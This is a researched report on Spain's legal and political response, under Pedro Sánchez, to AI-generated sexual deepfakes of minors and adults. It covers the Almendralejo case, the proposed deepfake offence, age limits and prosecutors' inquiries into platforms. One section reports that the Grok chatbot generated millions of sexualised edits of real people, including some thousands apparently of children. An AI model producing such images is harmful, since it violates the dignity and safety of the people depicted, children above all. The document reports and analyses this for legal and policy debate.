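# Pedro Sánchez on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and the protection of minors online

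## The Almendralejo case and the law that applied to it

Pedro Sánchez has been prime minister of Spain since 2018. He lost the general election of 29 November 2026, resigned the next day as leader of the Socialist party (PSOE) and will not take up his seat in parliament (Bruni 2026, *Pedro Sánchez dimite tras la derrota electoral del 29N*). He stays on as acting prime minister until a successor takes over, probably at the head of a coalition of the conservative People's Party and the far right, according to Monrosi (2026, *Pedro Sánchez pierde el Gobierno y evita aclarar si dimitirá*). In 2023, schoolboys in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in the southwestern region of Extremadura, used an AI app to make fake nude images of local girls. The case matters to Sánchez's AI policy because his government afterwards made such images, and the safety of children online, one of its themes.

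A sexual deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. The boys made theirs with a nudification app, an AI tool that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. If the person is a minor, the deepfake can also be child sexual abuse material, which is sexual imagery of minors, real or AI-generated. The Spanish Penal Code calls this material child pornography, and the term appears below where the code or a court uses it.

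### The images and the app

Sánchez Benítez (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Jaén, gives the fullest account of the facts in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, based on the judgment. In August or September 2023 the boys copied photographs of girls from the girls' social media profiles. Through links on Telegram they had found at least two tools, the ClothOff website and a Telegram bot, which put the girls' faces on naked bodies. They then shared the results in two WhatsApp groups, and one girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing.

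ClothOff, the service behind the website, charged €10 for 25 images and advertised with the slogan "Undress anybody, undress girls for free", according to Euronews' *Spanish town shocked by AI nudes of teenage girls* (2023). Inspectors from the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), which can fine people and companies for misusing personal data, tested it in March 2024. The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* describes how they clicked past a notice that users had to be over 18 and could not use other people's photographs without permission. They then logged in with a Google account, uploaded a picture of a person and pressed a button marked "undress", and the same person appeared naked. The Telegram bot also let the user forward the image to others immediately. ClothOff promised on its website that it kept no data and that processing pictures of minors was impossible, but a day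 later the inspectors could still open the fake nude at an address on ClothOff's domain.

The case became public in September 2023, when mothers went to the police and the press. One of them, Miriam Al Adib, wrote on Instagram about what had happened to her 14-year-old daughter and urged other girls to tell their parents. Another mother said that someone had tried to blackmail her daughter with the pictures. AFP's *Spain probes AI generated fake nudes of minors* (2023) reported that local police had received 11 complaints by 19 September. Spanish media put the number of possible victims at around 20.

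Accounts differ slightly on the number and ages of the victims. Euronews reported more than 20 girls, the youngest aged 11. The youth court found 20 victims aged 11 to 15, while a later report by three Spanish ministries, Gobierno de España's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal* (2026), gives more than 20 aged 11 to 17. The court's figures are the safest to use because they are findings of fact and match the number of offences in the judgment. However, they cover only the victims in that case, and there may have been others.

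### Which crime was it?

A prosecutor received a 200-page police file with some 20 complaints and had to decide whether the images were a crime, according to El Cronista's *Una fiscalía busca determinar si la creación de imágenes de desnudos*. The answer was obvious to the parents, but criminal lawyers were less sure.

Manuel Cancio, professor of criminal law at the Autonomous University of Madrid, explained the difficulty to Euronews. The obvious candidate was the offence of passing on intimate images of someone without consent, which protects privacy. A fake nude does touch on the victim's privacy because it uses her real face. But the offence concerns the image as a whole, and the body in it is not hers, so it reveals nothing true about her that she had kept hidden. Cancio accepted that the effect on a victim could be very similar to that of a real nude picture. He said the law was "one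 step behind". He thought the crime against moral integrity might work. This Spanish category punishes degrading treatment of a person, and he described it as a sort of catch-all for conduct that nobody knows where else to put.

Leandro Núñez, a technology lawyer, looked at it from the viewer's side: what counted was whether the picture appeared real and the face was identifiable, and on that basis he thought several offences possible, child pornography among them. The choice mattered a good deal for the penalty. Núñez put a crime against moral integrity at six months to two years in prison, whereas Eloi Font, another lawyer whom Euronews interviewed, thought that an offence akin to reproducing sexual images of minors could bring five to nine years. (Those are terms for adults. Youth courts impose measures of a different kind.)

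The Penal Code was clearer on child pornography than the caution of 2023 suggests. Since a 2015 reform that brought an EU directive into Spanish law, article 189 has covered realistic images of a minor taking part in sexually explicit conduct, or of a minor's sexual organs if the purpose is mainly sexual. "Realistic" includes artificial images that look real. Gobierno de España adds that 2015 guidance from the State Prosecutor's Office treats real and virtual images as equivalent, and that the article covers making such images, distributing them and possessing them for one's own use. The ministries wrote their report to argue for criminal investigations, so their reading is not neutral, but the wording of the code supports it on this point.

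Cancio's objection is also much weaker here, because the Supreme Court has held, in rulings that the ministries cite, that article 189 protects the dignity and safety of children in general. A prosecutor therefore does not have to show that the picture exposed anything real about a particular girl. The definition might well not cover an image that leaves a girl in underwear, in no sexual pose. Such images are a realistic possibility, since by May 2025 the AEPD's inspectors had found ClothOff offering some users a "mini bikini" version free of charge.

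The second route, article 173.1, punishes degrading treatment that seriously harms a person's moral integrity. The article does not mention images, so it can be interpreted to cover both real and fake ones. According to the ministries' report, the Supreme Court has accepted that a single serious act can be enough, and that the offender need not have acted in order to humiliate.

### The sentence and the fine

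On 20 June 2024 the youth court in Badajoz, the provincial capital, found 15 boys responsible for 20 counts of distributing child pornography and 20 counts of degrading treatment. The judge found that the pictures showed bodies that realistically appeared to be the girls' own, in poses that emphasised the sexual organs, which is close to the wording of article 189. The judge also found that the circulation of the pictures had humiliated and distressed the girls, which supported the charge of degrading treatment under article 173.1. There was no conviction for blackmail.

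Each boy received a year of supervised release, a form of probation, with training in sex education, responsible use of technology and gender equality. The boys got their phones back after a factory reset. The judgment contains nothing on compensation, which surprised Sánchez Benítez, who could not tell whether the families had given it up or meant to claim it elsewhere.

The judgment is also a *sentencia de conformidad*, an agreed sentence in which the accused accept the charges, so nobody had to argue Cancio's point or exactly what "realistic images" covers before the judge. The judgment shows that a prosecutor could obtain a conviction under the existing code, but it carries less weight as a precedent than 40 counts against 15 boys might suggest.

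The AEPD opened a separate investigation in September 2023, based on press reports. It received a complaint from one of the families a few days later and eventually traced some of the distribution to one boy. Its decision dates from 12 September 2025 and became public on 6 November. The agency set the fine at €2,000 and cut it to €1,200 because the offender admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. Calero's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* reports that Spanish media called it the first financial penalty in Europe for this kind of content. The decision does not name the town, but agency sources confirmed the link to Almendralejo to the newspaper Ara. Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025) adds that the boy's family paid the fine and that further fines were possible.

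The legal basis was article 6(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. A person's image is personal data, even after manipulation, as long as people can still identify her, and spreading it counts as processing. The boy had neither the girls' consent nor any other ground on the list, so the processing was unlawful. Unlike the privacy offence that Cancio discussed, this breach does not depend on whether the body in the picture is real.

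The law firm ECIJA called the fine derisory compared with the harm such images do (*Misuse of deepfakes in Spain*, 2025). Sánchez Benítez wondered whether it should have been imposed at all, since the boy had already received a sentence for the same acts and Spanish law forbids punishing someone twice on the same grounds. A month after the fine, the AEPD issued only a warning to a 13-year-old boy who had shared a fake nude of a girl, made from a photograph on her Instagram profile. Spanish criminal law does not apply to children under 14, so no youth court could try him, but data protection law still applied.

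The company or person behind ClothOff went unpunished. The AEPD opened an inquiry into the service in February 2024 and spent more than a year on it. It asked the Estonian data protection authority about a possible link to a company there, without result. It obtained a name for the holder of the web domain, but its letter came back because the address was incomplete. At least one of its emails bounced. By April 2025 the original site was offline and the service was running from a new domain. The agency closed the file because it could not identify anyone responsible.

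### Minors, adults and the cases of 2026

The law in force before any reform did cover fake nudes of minors, mainly through article 189. Adults had weaker protection. Article 189, the only clear criminal rule against making or keeping such an image without sharing it, does not cover images of adults. The privacy offence has the defect that Cancio described, and Sánchez Benítez agrees with him about it. That leaves the offence of degrading treatment, perhaps the offences against honour, and a complaint to the AEPD.

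Sánchez Benítez thinks the existing offence of degrading treatment is enough, so he sees no need for Article 173 bis, the new offence that Sánchez's government proposed. He argues that degrading treatment fits the wrong done to the victim better than a privacy offence would, because a sexual deepfake harms a person by treating them as an object, and that courts can apply it to victims of any age. His reading of the code is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The ministries cite two convictions for crimes against moral integrity, the one from Badajoz and one from Almería in 2025. Both cases involved sexual images of minors, so the court could also convict for child pornography. Neither shows how a court would rule if the victim were an adult and degrading treatment were the only charge.

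Similar cases continued after Almendralejo. In July 2026 the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, was investigating a 14-year-old in La Rioja, in the north, for making sexual deepfakes of nine girls at his secondary school. The images had reached 40,000 views, according to Qué!'s *Deepfakes de menores en un instituto* (2026), probably a far larger audience than that of two WhatsApp groups. He was accused of child pornography, corruption of minors and the discovery and disclosure of secrets, according to Libertad Digital's *Investigado un joven de 14 años por desnudar con IA* (2026). The last of these is a privacy offence, so three years after Almendralejo investigators were still using the category that Cancio had thought a poor fit. By August, police in Langreo, a town in Asturias, had identified 15 possible victims of AI-generated nudes, 13 of whom had filed complaints,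 according to Coro (2026), in *La Policía investiga la difusión en Langreo de imágenes falsas*.

### How Spain makes an organic law

Adding an offence with a prison penalty to the Penal Code requires an organic law, because prison takes away a person's liberty and the Spanish constitution requires organic laws for rules that develop fundamental rights. The government first approves a draft (*anteproyecto*) and sends it to advisory bodies such as the General Council of the Judiciary, the AEPD and the Council of State, whose reports are not binding. It then approves the text again as a bill (*proyecto de ley*) and sends it to Congress, the lower house. Deputies can amend the bill, but 176 of the 350 must vote for the whole text in the final vote. The Senate can propose changes or a veto, but Congress makes the final decision. If parliament is dissolved before the process ends, pending bills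 lapse, and a new government that wants the same law has to introduce it again. Sánchez's organic law for the protection of minors in digital environments (the minors bill) began as a draft in June 2024, reached Congress in March 2025 and lapsed with the dissolution of parliament in October 2026.

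## The bill to make sexual deepfakes a crime

As a first step, on 30 January 2024, four months after the mothers in Almendralejo had gone to the police, Sánchez's cabinet set up a committee of academics, officials and representatives of civil society and youth organisations. Its task was to recommend ways of making the digital environment safer for children, according to the explanatory notes in the Government of Spain's *Preliminary Draft Organic Law for the Protection of Minors in Digital Environments*. Sánchez also committed himself to a broad national agreement on protecting children online. On 4 March he met the main technology companies operating in Spain and proposed that they help apply measures to protect minors. His justice minister, Félix Bolaños, mentioned the agreement and the meeting when he presented the draft minors bill on 4 June, according to *The Government of Spain makes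 progress on the protection of minors* (2024), a summary from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office.

The government planned to send the bill to parliament after the summer, but did not do so until 25 March 2025. The competition and audiovisual regulator, CNMC (2024), adopted its advisory report on 22 July 2024. The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs the courts, did not adopt its own until 13 November. The government also had to notify the European Commission, because the draft set technical requirements for devices and digital services.

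Bolaños said that the final bill took in contributions from many Spanish organisations and from the Commission. But José León Alapont, who teaches criminal law at the University of Valencia, wrote in *Lineamientos de política criminal y técnica legislativa en el Proyecto de Ley* (2025) that the part on the Penal Code had not changed at all. He is right about the core of Article 173 bis, since the notes to the draft and to the bill define the new offence in the same terms.

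### Article 173 bis, element by element

The bill that the Congreso de los Diputados published in April 2025 would make it a crime to spread, show or hand over a fake image of someone's body or a fake recording of their voice without that person's authorisation and with intent to undermine their moral integrity. The material must appear real and simulate a sexual or seriously degrading situation. The article covers fakes made with AI or "any other technology", so a convincing montage from an ordinary image editor would also count.

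The article does not list making an image as an offence. The three acts it does list all require a second person to receive or see the image, though León Alapont reads "show" as requiring only one viewer. The offender does not have to be the person who made the image, so a pupil who forwards a fake nude received from a friend could also commit the offence. Some accounts gave a different impression. La Marea's *Las claves de la ley de protección de menores* (2025) reported that the reform would punish deepfakes with prison, and the government's summary, La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain strengthens the protection of minors in digital environments* (2025), described the deepfakes themselves as crimes.

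The bill would make it a crime to share a sexual deepfake without the person's consent, even if, as the CGPJ pointed out, the person had agreed to its creation. A woman who let her partner create a fake nude of her would still be a victim if he sent it to his friends without her consent.

The required intent is probably the weakest part of the article. León Alapont finds it unacceptable that someone who uses another person's image for a joke, with no further aim, would go unpunished. In the explanatory memorandum, the government prefers moral integrity to honour as the basis of the offence, partly because people who spread sexual deepfakes do not always want to insult the victim and may only want to earn money from a pornographic site. Yet the owner of such a site could deny having the purpose that the article requires. For the existing offence of degrading treatment, article 173.1, the Supreme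 Court does not require that the offender acted in order to humiliate. Under the new article, the prosecutor would have to prove the intent, though judges might well infer it from the picture itself, since anyone who sends a fake nude around a school knows roughly what it will do to the girl.

In return, the prosecutor would not have to prove harm. Article 173.1 requires serious damage to the victim's moral integrity, whereas Article 173 bis requires only the aim of causing damage. León Alapont would drop the intent requirement and instead require that the act cause serious damage. His version would cover the joker and the site owner, but it would also bring back disputes over how serious the damage was, and much of the uncertainty that victims face under Article 173.1.

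He also objects to the requirement that the material appear real. A person can be recognisable, and humiliated, in a picture with an obvious flaw such as a hand with six fingers. The government defends the requirement by arguing that a fake does more harm when people cannot tell it from a real image. This makes sense for a picture that reaches strangers, but less sense in a school, where classmates may know that a picture came from an app and pass it on anyway. The article would probably still cover a picture with an extra finger, because such a picture can look real overall, but it would not cover a crude montage.

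A more practical problem is that the article refers to sexual "situations". León Alapont warns that this could exclude a manipulated image in which the person is not taking part in a sexual act. That might include a plain standing nude, the typical product of a nudification app. The government clearly meant to cover such images, since it says in the memorandum that the article is aimed at pornographic deepfakes, and a court would probably agree. Still, León Alapont's suggested wording, "material of sexual content", would have removed the doubt. He also finds it odd that degrading material has to be *seriously* degrading while any sexual content is enough.

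The penalty is one to two years in prison, or 18 months to two years if the victim is a minor or a person with a disability who needs special protection. If the offender spreads the material through the media or the internet so that many people can see it, the judge must choose a sentence from the upper half of the range. León Alapont thinks this clause would apply to almost every case, since people now share nearly everything online. Other criminal lawyers he cites defend the clause, arguing that online distribution does more harm. León Alapont would also have allowed a fine for less serious cases. The CGPJ wanted a heavier penalty when the offender is the victim's spouse or partner, but the bill does not include one.

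The bill would also have required judges to order the removal of the material and the interruption or blocking of services that mainly offer it. Existing criminal procedure law already allows them to order these measures provisionally during an investigation.

The CGPJ noted that, because of the article's place in the code, a person who threatened to publish a sexual deepfake could also be charged with the offence of threats. That offence covers threats to commit certain crimes, including crimes against moral integrity. The charge would help in blackmail cases like the one a mother in Almendralejo described.

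### Three cases

If a 15-year-old boy shares a fake nude of a 14-year-old classmate, a youth court can already find him responsible for child pornography and degrading treatment and put him on supervised release. The boys in Almendralejo faced the same consequences. Article 173 bis would probably replace the degrading treatment charge and change little else, because its prison terms are for adults. A 13-year-old boy would face no criminal case under existing law or the bill.

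If the person sharing the picture were 18, distributing child pornography under Article 189 would already carry one to five years, well above the two-year maximum of Article 173 bis. His lawyer might argue that the new article should apply instead because it is more specific. That argument would be hard to win, because the two articles protect different interests and the court in Badajoz had already combined Article 189 with degrading treatment.

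The new article would matter more to an adult whose colleague passes a fake nude of her around the office. Today a prosecutor would probably charge him under Article 173.1, which carries six months to two years in prison, and would have to show that the damage to her was serious. If he used the picture to open a false profile in her name and she suffered harassment or humiliation as a result, he could get three months to a year, or a fine, under Article 172 ter. She could also accuse him of insult or complain to the AEPD. Under Article 173 bis he would face one to two years, and at least 18 months if he had put the picture where a large number of people could see it. The maximum would still be two years, and a first offender could still avoid prison because judges can suspend sentences of that length. But the minimum would be higher, and a rule that explicitly covers the conduct would mean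 the case no longer depended on whether a court considers a fake nude degrading enough. This is the best answer to Sánchez Benítez, who thinks the existing offence is sufficient.

In the third case, a man makes a fake nude of an adult acquaintance and keeps it on his computer. This is not clearly a crime under current law and would not be one under Article 173 bis. Data protection law is unlikely to help the acquaintance either, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities. If the person in the picture is a minor, keeping it for personal use is already punishable under Article 189 by three months to a year in prison or a fine.

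The bill does not make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it. Whether it should depends on why such deepfakes are wrong. If they are wrong because of what other people see and think, a picture that nobody else sees does little damage. But in the memorandum the government also describes the wrong as treating a person as an object for consumption, and by that reasoning, making the picture wrongs the person in it even if nobody else sees it.

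### Online bans, false profiles and pornography

The bill contained three other changes to the Penal Code. The first was a new penalty barring an offender from social networks, forums or other online spaces connected with the crime for between one month and ten years. La Moncloa presented it as a ban on contacting the victim, but under the text it can also exclude someone from a whole platform. The Supreme Court had already accepted in 2022 that a judge can ban an offender from a virtual place where the crime happened, but the government wanted an explicit rule, which León Alapont also prefers.

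He doubts that it would work. An offender can open a false profile or borrow a friend's account, and platforms would have no duty to report him. León Alapont would limit the penalty to a ban on contacting the victim, the person most likely to notice a breach, and leave the offender free to read what others post. The government answers in the memorandum that the judge must give reasons for the scope of each ban and leave the person access to unrelated sites. This addresses the worry about proportionality, at least on paper, but not the problem of enforcement.

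The bill also left the online ban out of the measures available to youth courts, although the debate began with young offenders. A youth judge can already forbid an offender to contact his victim by any means, including online, but León Alapont points out that banning him from the platform would require a change to the law on young offenders. He proposes such a change, with a maximum ban of two years.

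The second change would raise the penalty for several sexual offences against minors to the upper half of the range when an adult uses a false identity, or lies about their age or sex, to win a child's trust. For example, under the bill, an adult who contacts a child under 16 online, proposes a meeting for sexual purposes and takes steps towards it would face one to three years in prison or a fine, and the upper half of that range if they had used a false profile.

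León Alapont found an unintended effect in the bill. When such contact leads to a sexual assault, the courts currently punish both crimes and add the penalties together. The bill made the false identity an aggravating factor in both, but Spanish law does not allow a judge to count the same circumstance twice. He fears that judges would respond by punishing only the assault, giving some offenders a shorter sentence than they would receive today. He proposes adding a provision to the code that the factor does not apply to the assault when the court also convicts for the contact.

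The third change is to article 186, on giving pornography to minors. The present offence requires "direct means", which makes it hard to use against someone who puts pornography where anyone can find it. The bill would cover any means, and also making the material available, as long as the person does so knowingly. The penalty is six months to a year in prison or a fine. The government wanted to reach people who offer pornography to an indiscriminate audience while clearly aware that it includes minors. León Alapont thinks the change adds almost nothing, because "knowingly" requires near certainty and a site owner could reply that children might have been there but he did not know they were. He also criticises the article for treating a child of nine and a teenager of 17 alike.

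Most of the bill lay outside criminal law. Manufacturers of phones, tablets, computers, televisions and consoles would have to include free parental controls and switch them on by default when the buyer first sets up the device, or face fines of up to €2 million. Minors would be barred from using loot boxes, the paid random prizes in video games, if the prize can be exchanged for money or other virtual objects. The bill would also give minors who are victims of sexual violence, including digital violence, a right to psychological support and legal advice at any hour. That support might have been more immediately useful to a girl like those in Almendralejo than a new offence.

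### From urgent procedure to lapse

The governing board of Congress sent the bill to the Justice Committee on 8 April 2025 and declared it urgent on 6 May, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para la protección de las personas menores* (2025). The urgent procedure halves the normal time limits. The European Audiovisual Observatory expected the bill to pass "in the coming months".

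The Congreso de los Diputados did not publish the parties' amendments to the bill until 4 December 2025, in *Enmiendas e índice de enmiendas al articulado* (2025). There were more than 200, including some from Sumar, the junior partner in Sánchez's coalition. The bill was still in the Justice Committee on its first anniversary in March 2026, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La ley para vetar las redes hasta los 16 años está aún* (2026). It lapsed when Sánchez called an early election on 5 October 2026. The PSOE's manifesto again promised to make sexual deepfakes a crime, but the party lost the election.

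The decision will therefore probably fall to the People's Party (PP) and the far-right party Vox, and the PSOE's text binds neither of them. On 26 November, the PP's group in Congress signed amendments that include a new version of article 3, which sets out the aims of the law (Grupo Parlamentario Popular, 2025). The PP could change those aims and still keep, rewrite or drop Article 173 bis.

The EU directive on violence against women, adopted in May 2024, requires Spain and other member states to make certain acts crimes by 14 June 2027, whoever governs. One is producing or altering images to make a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making them accessible to the public by digital means, without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Threatening to do so in order to coerce someone must also be a crime, and the maximum penalty must be at least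 a year in prison. The directive does not require Spain to punish someone who makes such an image but doesn't share it.

A new government could argue that the offence of degrading treatment already meets these requirements. The argument would be stronger if a Spanish court had convicted someone on that charge alone for a deepfake of an adult. Reviving Article 173 bis would be safer, but its wording would probably need to change. The first change would be to remove the requirement of intent to undermine the victim's moral integrity, because the directive covers intentional conduct that is likely to cause serious harm, whatever its purpose.

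## Age limits, platform liability and the request to prosecutors

Article 173 bis would have punished people who share fake nudes. From late 2025, Sánchez increasingly blamed the companies whose services carry such images and, in X's case, also generate them.

### Sánchez's case against the platforms

On 11 November 2025, Sánchez spoke in Madrid at the presentation of the study Digital Childhood 2025. He compared the digital space to "a kind of Wild West" and argued that people should not accept online what they would never allow offline, especially when the victims may be children, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez asks for the support of the parliamentary groups* (2025). The wrongdoers he described were mostly users, such as bullies in WhatsApp groups and adults who pose as teenagers. His main remedy was the minors bill, which he asked the other parties to support.

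Three months later, on 3 February 2026, he opened the World Governments Summit in Dubai with an attack on the platforms themselves. He described social media as a failed state in which "laws are ignored and crimes are tolerated". La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez announces that Spain will ban access to digital platforms* (2026) sets out the five measures he announced:

- a ban on social media for children under 16, with a duty on platforms to check age effectively
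- legal liability for executives whose platforms fail to remove illegal or hateful content
- a new offence of manipulating algorithms and amplifying illegal content
- work with prosecutors to investigate possible offences by Grok, TikTok and Instagram
- a "Hate and Polarisation Footprint", a system to track how far each platform feeds hate speech

The proposed offence of amplification departs furthest from the usual view that only users are responsible for what they post. Social media companies write the software that determines which posts millions of people see, and Sánchez wanted to hold them responsible for that. A company that only stored posts could plausibly blame the people who wrote them.

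The government's spokesperson, Elma Saiz, said the same day that the changes to the law would begin the following week, according to La Moncloa (2026). But Ara's *Sánchez will establish criminal responsibilities for tech executives who misuse algorithms* (2026) reported that on 2 July Sánchez was still announcing that criminal liability for executives would be added to the minors bill. The bill lapsed three months later. In September he appeared alongside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and called for rules on AI to avoid a "lawless jungle", according to The Objective's *Sánchez pide regular la inteligencia artificial junto a Macron* (2026). He also defended the age limit of 16 there.

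### How the age limit changed

The age limit began as a data protection rule. Under the GDPR, a social network that relies on a child's consent to process personal data needs a parent's agreement if the child is under 16, though member states can lower that age to 13. Spain chose 14, and the minors bill would have raised it to 16. In November 2025 Sánchez described this as raising the minimum age for opening a social media account, which was slightly imprecise because a 15-year-old could still have opened one with a parent's agreement.

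The ban Sánchez announced in Dubai did not depend on parents. In July 2026 the PSOE and Sumar agreed on a narrower ban, which would keep under-16s off social networks with "harmful content". Platforms would have to show the regulator CNMC that they avoided addictive designs, did not expose minors to harm and protected their privacy, according to El Plural's *PSOE y Sumar pactan prohibir el acceso de menores de 16 años* (2026). Presumably a platform that met these conditions could keep its younger users, which would give platforms a reason to change their designs.

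The European Commission proposed its own minimum age for social media in September. Sánchez welcomed the proposal as a step against the "techno-oligarchs" and recalled that Spain had pushed for it, according to *Sánchez recuerda que España impulsó la edad mínima para redes sociales* (Muñoz, 2026). On 29 September, the deputies drafting the final text of the minors bill still planned to continue "in the coming weeks", according to *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales continuará* (Europa Press, 2026). Sánchez called the election six days later. During the campaign, the PSOE promised to ban under-16s from social media within a year and restrict their use of AI, according to *El PSOE promete restringir la IA a menores de 16 años* (Santos, 2026).

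### How a platform would check age

Many sites just ask users to state their age. ClothOff did so, and the AEPD's inspectors clicked past the notice. The PSOE wanted everyone to use a public, anonymous tool instead. Such tools generally separate the identity check from the visit to the site. An app checks an official identity document once and stores on the phone a digitally signed statement that the owner is over 16. The platform verifies the signature and learns only that the user is over 16, not their name or date of birth. If the tool works as intended, the body that issued the statement does not learn which site the person visited.

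The Spanish government already had an app for keeping minors off pornographic sites. An article by the journalist Carlos del Castillo, in a list published by the AEPD, reported that the app had passed its last security test and was waiting for the European solution. Another article reported that the digital industry distrusted "hard control" of age.

Privacy campaigners can object that any age-verification system makes adults prove their age too, and that users must trust whoever runs it to keep them anonymous. A well-designed tool addresses most of these concerns, but users cannot easily check what the issuer records. The tool also cannot detect when a 14-year-old has borrowed an older brother's phone.

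All 20 victims that the court identified in the Almendralejo case were under 16, and the boys had copied the photographs from the girls' social media profiles. An effective age limit would have removed that source, but only by keeping the girls off social media. The boys could still have photographed them at school, and they found their tools through Telegram and shared the results on WhatsApp. Agencia SINC's *Prohibir el acceso a las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* raises the broader concern that a ban may leave deeper problems of the digital environment untouched.

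### Grok and the three million images

Grok is the AI chatbot built into X, Elon Musk's social network. It gained an image feature on 29 December 2025, and users soon began asking it to edit photographs of real people to show them in fewer clothes. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed such edits. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked or restricted Grok for a time, and the EU later banned AI systems of this kind.

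The figure Spanish ministers quoted most, three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, with the help of AI, and from that estimated a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Twenty-nine of the 101 were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

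The sample is large enough for the first estimate. The second depends on 101 pictures, so chance alone could put it anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in judging age would add to the uncertainty. In a separate count, which appears in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), The New York Times ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Drawing on both analyses, The Decoder puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more in nine days, so the order of magnitude seems right.

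The content of the images is less certain, because the CCDH did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some may show invented people, or adults who edited their own pictures. Gobierno de España, the technical report that three Spanish ministries published in February, called the estimated three million images "nudes" in its summary, although a sexualised image need not be a nude. The report also said that users "are creating" an image every 41 seconds, but that rate applied only to sexualised images of children during the 11 days when the feature had few limits.

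### The other figures

Sánchez's office also said that one in five young people in Spain had been victims of AI-generated nudes while they were minors. The figure comes from Save the Children, apparently from *Redes que atrapan* (Burriel, 2025), which draws on a survey by a university research group on child victimisation. Respondents were reporting on their own childhoods, so the figure includes cases that nobody took to the police, but it also depends on what people remember and how they understood the question.

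There are reasons to treat Save the Children's figure for fake nudes with caution. Much of the respondents' childhood came before nudification apps were widely available. According to the charity's own headline, almost all of them reported sexual violence online, which suggests a very broad definition or an unusual sample. In a large school survey that the ministries cite, almost one in ten students had received sexual proposals from adults or felt pressure to send images of themselves. It would be odd if fake nudes were twice as common as that. However, official records surely miss most cases. The helpline of Spain's cybersecurity institute received 1,112 queries between January 2025 and 12 February 2026, about 40% of them potentially criminal, and these covered sextortion and other offences as well as deepfakes.

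The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and reports child abuse imagery, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. That is about 265 times as many, but the ratio means little with such a small starting number. The count covers the whole internet rather than Spain, and it depends partly on where the IWF's analysts looked. Ara's *Sánchez against X, Meta and TikTok for the child pornography* (2026) shows how much searching can affect such counts: in 2023 Meta reported 30.6 million cases of abuse material to the American clearing house, while Apple reported 267 because it does not scan for it. Still, no plausible change in searching explains a rise from 13 videos to thousands, and Ara adds that two-thirds of the 2025 videos fell into the most serious British category.

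The ministries also reported that deepfakes had risen from 500,000 in 2023 to eight million in 2025, and that 98% were pornographic. They attributed these figures to the European Commission, but their footnote cites a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, and the eight million figure was a projection.

### A request, not an order

On 17 February 2026 the cabinet decided to ask prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok. It used Article 8 of the prosecutors' statute, BOE's *Ley 50/1981, de 30 de diciembre* (1982), which lets the government ask the Attorney General to bring court proceedings to defend the public interest. The justice minister normally passes on the request, though the prime minister can also make it directly. The Attorney General, Teresa Peramato, who can refuse the request, then has to hear the board of senior Supreme Court prosecutors, decide whether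 the action is viable and appropriate, and give the government her reasons.

As of 17 February, the Spanish cabinet's decision had led only to a request that prosecutors investigate. The government nominates the Attorney General, so its requests carry more weight than a citizen's complaint. AFP correctly reported a request from the start, in Citizen Digital's *Spanish govt seeks probe into X, Meta, TikTok over AI child porn* (2026). Reuters reported that Spain had "ordered" prosecutors to investigate, in The Star's *Spain to probe X, Meta, TikTok over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). Ara did too, as did Hubenko (2026) in *Spain to investigate big tech over AI child abuse imagery*, although both Reuters and Hubenko also quoted Sánchez's announcement that the government would "ask".

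The ministries' technical report, which accompanied the request, listed four suspected offences under articles 189 and 189 bis of the Penal Code: making child pornography, distributing it, possessing or knowingly accessing it, and spreading content that encourages such crimes. It added degrading treatment under article 173.1 and mentioned related crimes such as threats and sextortion. Prosecutors can pursue the four main offences without a complaint from a victim.

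Sánchez accused all three companies of possible crimes through "the creation and dissemination of child pornography" with their AI, but in the ministries' report, only the material on Grok concerns a company's own AI making the images. For Instagram, the ministries cited research finding that it recommended accounts with links to abuse material stored elsewhere. For TikTok, they cited an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, which found 40 accounts, with a combined 1.5 million followers, publishing sexualised videos of minors, real or AI-generated. The ministries also noted that foreign investigations of TikTok did not focus on the direct generation of child pornography.

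TikTok replied that such material was "abhorrent and categorically prohibited on our platform" and that it had robust systems to stop people who tried to exploit young users. X and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### The TikTok case of November 2026

Peramato's answer to the February request does not appear to have become public. The criminal case that followed began instead with a new investigation of TikTok, which Maldita.es published on 9 November 2026. In 35 days its journalists had found 1,183 videos of explicit child sexual abuse, with 48 million views, and 26,271 profiles, according to *La Fiscalia investiga TikTok per l'abús sexual infantil* (2026). Maldita.es's foundation took the evidence to prosecutors.

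On 11 November, acting on that complaint, Peramato assigned the case to Elvira Tejada, the senior prosecutor for cybercrime (Maldita.es, 2026). Sánchez announced the inquiry on X the same day, less than three weeks before the election, and said that impunity on social media was over (À Punt, *La Fiscalia obri diligències per la difusió de material d'abús infantil*, 2026). Two days later Tejada reported TikTok to a court and asked for the urgent removal of the videos and a secret investigation to identify those responsible (El Constitucional, *La Fiscalía denuncia a TikTok y pide la retirada urgente de vídeos*, 2026).

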